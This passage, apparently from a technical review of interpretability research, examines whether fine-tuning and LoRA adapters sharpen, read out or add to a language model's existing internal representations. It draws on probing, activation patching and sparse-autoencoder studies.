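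However, the sharper circles did not explain the better answers. Todd and colleagues copied the fine-tuned model's values into the base model, but only within the planes that hold the circles for the starting month and the offset. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying values within a random subspace of the same size did no better. Copying the 16 directions along which the two models differed most recovered most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Those directions may carry an improved calculation, or they may already carry the answer by that layer. Any successful adapter would have to represent the answer somewhere.

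They also trained an adapter only to bring the circles for the starting month and offset closer to their ideal shape, without training it on the answers. It reached 73.3%, but copying the circles into the base model again barely helped, so training an adapter to produce a certain geometry evidently changes other things too.

A second task, in which Llama had to break lines of text at a fixed width, gave a similar result. Llama's states for the number of characters so far lay roughly on a helix. An adapter trained with ordinary fine-tuning cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, while the fit to an ideal helix rose only from 0.69 to 0.73. An adapter trained on the helix alone raised the fit to 0.93 but left a larger error of 7.3 characters.

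In an earlier study of whole network components, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of seven boxes and their contents, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Goat-7B, the same model with a LoRA adapter trained on the unrelated task of arithmetic, was right 82% of the time.

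In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads were enough to reproduce the full model's accuracy. Some find the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position on, and the rest retrieve the object's name. Prakash and colleagues then kept only the same 72 heads in Goat-7B and replaced the output of every other head with its average. Accuracy was 73%, about nine tenths of Goat's full accuracy, compared with 1% for random sets of heads. But when they searched for Goat's own circuit from scratch, they found 175 heads, roughly the original set plus about a hundred more, so fine-tuning kept the mechanism and added heads to it.

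To find which step had improved, they introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both read the same input. Copying the outputs of the name-fetching heads from Goat into Llama brought Llama up to Goat's accuracy. This is weak evidence that the models share representations, because those heads write the answer almost directly to the output, and a copied answer would be right however Goat had arrived at it. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also improved accuracy substantially. Llama's own later heads then had to turn the position into a name, so the two models must encode positions in compatible ways.

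### Existing features that reach the output

An adapter can also improve a model's answers by connecting them to information that the base model has but does not express. Shkolnikov's study includes vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in text. With prompting alone, their estimates of the finger angles had an average error of at least 20.0°. A linear probe on the frozen states of one of these models, Gemma 3 4B, was off by 6.59°. After LoRA training on 2,000 images, the same model's written answers were off by 6.51°. Shkolnikov concludes that the geometry was already there and that the adapter read it out.

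Although their average errors matched, the written answers had a lower R² than the probe (0.400 against 0.505), because 6.4% of the written answers missed by more than 20° and R² weights large misses more heavily than average error does.

The adapter also changed more than the last step. In the frozen model, the R² of linear probes fell from 0.505 at the first layer to 0.197 at layer 28, but with the adapter it fell only to 0.314. The best adapted layer reached 0.532, not much better than the base model's best layer, so the adapter seems mainly to have reduced the loss of information through the network. This would not account for the Latent Critic, whose adapted states outperform the frozen ones from layer 15 and score far higher than any single frozen layer.

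For text, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. Probes could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models could not do so in their own answers and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made these answers worse on average. For statements containing a negation, probes decoded truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models answered badly on these statements, but post-training repaired their answers.

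Laubrock then showed how a new connection can form by adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. This improved the model's judgments of authorship for newspaper and textbook material but reversed them for chat messages. On the chat messages, its answers followed the predictions of a probe trained on the base model's states for news texts. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to base its answers on a direction that already existed in the base model and pointed the wrong way for chats. If the adapter had computed authorship afresh, there would be no particular reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as the probe.

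Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, and found that the weights behind the change in authorship judgments lay in the early layers of the two models with saved checkpoints. The term "readout" should therefore not suggest that only the final layers change. Copying hidden states between checkpoints showed that, from the middle of the network onwards, the hidden states after the text, at the question and the start of the answer, carried the change. In earlier layers, the hidden states of the text itself contributed in one of the two models.

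Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in simpler models whose skills they controlled. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, they built small transformers with known skills, such as counting one letter in a string, and fine-tuned them to count another. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, so a model could succeed by doing its old count and adding a constant. They call this kind of change, built on an existing skill, a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons could bring the old skill back, and a linear probe could still recover the answers the original model would have given. Because they designed the tasks so that a relevant skill already existed, the result doesn't show what happens when a model has none.

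### Do adapters add new features?

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, argues that LoRA adds features largely separate from those of the base model. Prasanth K trained adapters of four ranks to make Gemma-2-9B follow instructions, then subtracted the base model's states from the adapted model's on the same texts. Sparse autoencoders trained on these differences each learned a dictionary of 16,384 features. Prasanth K compared these dictionaries with an existing one of the same size for the base model's states. On average, a new feature and its closest match in the base model's dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.071, where 1 would mean the same direction.

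Prasanth K compares this figure with zero, the expected cosine between two random directions, but each match is the highest of 16,384 cosines. In the model's 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or 0.0167. The largest of 16,384 such values is typically about 0.066, or 3.94 standard deviations above zero. The study's medians run from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so the typical new feature was no closer to the base model's features than a random direction would be.

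Differences in dictionary training could produce this result. Two dictionaries can divide the same states differently, and features that rarely activate may stay close to their random starting directions. The obvious baseline is the match between two dictionaries trained separately on the base model's states, but the study doesn't include it, as Prasanth K acknowledges.

The angles between subspaces suggest that the most prominent directions of the two dictionaries overlap more than chance would predict. For the 256 leading directions of each dictionary, the mean principal angle was 73.7°, compared with about 77° for random subspaces of that size. For the 64 leading directions, the mean angle was within 2° of 73.7°, compared with about 83.5° for random subspaces.

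The base dictionary also failed to rebuild the differences, with an error larger than the differences themselves at every layer and rank. This too is weak evidence of new structure. The dictionary learned to rebuild complete states, and its thresholds and constant terms suit those, so it could fail on a small difference even if that difference consisted entirely of familiar features. A fairer test would run the dictionary on the base and adapted states separately and compare which features activate. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues that ran base dictionaries on complete states from fine-tuned models. For Mistral-7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model, but for Gemma v1 2B it did poorly.

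In Prasanth K's study, CKA between base and adapted states stayed above 0.93 throughout. One would expect this of a small change whether or not it contained anything new. The adapters also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so it is unclear whether they had learned much. Gröger and colleagues' work with a made-up cipher is better evidence that an adapter can store something new.

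### Learned directions that depend on the random seed

Even a well-trained direction may be hard to interpret by itself. Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors on Gemma 3 12B to give a meaningless codename the role of a real function, such as dividing by four. Training used only the function's inputs and outputs, but the model could afterwards describe the function. The learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the vector from the codename's usual state to the state for the function's real name, even though adding that vector works well in early layers. Five training runs that differed only in their random seed also produced vectors quite dissimilar to one another.

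Vectors learned in different runs can have low cosine similarity and still work through the same mechanism. Suppose later layers respond to only one direction, and each learned vector has a component of length 1 along it plus a random component of length 3 that has no effect on those layers. All the vectors then work equally well, but the cosine similarity between any two is only about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Each has a similarity of 0.32 with the direction that matters, and the average of five has a similarity of 0.60 because the random parts partly cancel. Averaging would bring no such improvement if the runs used different mechanisms.

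A low similarity between a learned direction and a natural one is therefore poor evidence that training created something new. Interpreting a single learned direction is also unreliable without retraining it several times. Comparing the vectors' effects is safer, for instance by checking whether they change later hidden states in the same way. Some learned directions can still be meaningful. When Wang and colleagues extracted the direction from an adapter trained to make safe choices, the output tokens closest to it included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The directions for their other tasks had no such readable meaning.

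### Geometry that changes without any training

The base model's geometry depends on its input, though all of these comparisons treat it as a fixed starting point. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's comparison of instructions, the distances between a model's states for 1,000 photographs reflected the number of people in them when the prompt was "How many people?" but not when it was "Are there people?" The prompt's effect was tiny in early layers and grew with depth.

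A shift accounted for the largest share of the movement. But shifts and rotations don't change which photographs are closer together and which are farther apart. Only a more flexible map could do that, such as the affine map that came close to reproducing the change. A linear probe can't find anything after an affine map that it couldn't find before, so the number of people was probably decodable after either question. The prompt amplified this information, making it prominent without any component being trained.

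Long reasoning can also reorganise a model's internal states. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, on block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replaced the names of the actions, such as "attack" for "pick up". Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the states for different words with the same role became more alike, and the states for different actions moved apart. Inserting averages of these later states early in the reasoning improved accuracy. Random vectors also helped in the early layers, perhaps by weakening the words' ordinary meanings, but from layer 20 onwards the averaged states worked better.

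QwQ-32B's base model showed nearly the same reorganisation as QwQ when it read QwQ's reasoning, only slightly more slowly. If Kharlapenko and colleagues had compared each model on its own writing, they might have attributed the geometry to training when it came mostly from the text. Any comparison of a base and an adapted model therefore has to give both models the same text, including the same instructions.

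It also suggests another baseline for a separating adapter. Training taught the Latent Critic what to look for, whereas the frozen model processed the conversation without a question about missing details. One could add a question such as "Did the user give every detail in this booking?" and train a linear probe on the frozen model's states after the question. If the probe did as well as the adapter, the base model could already compare the request with the booking, though perhaps only when prompted.
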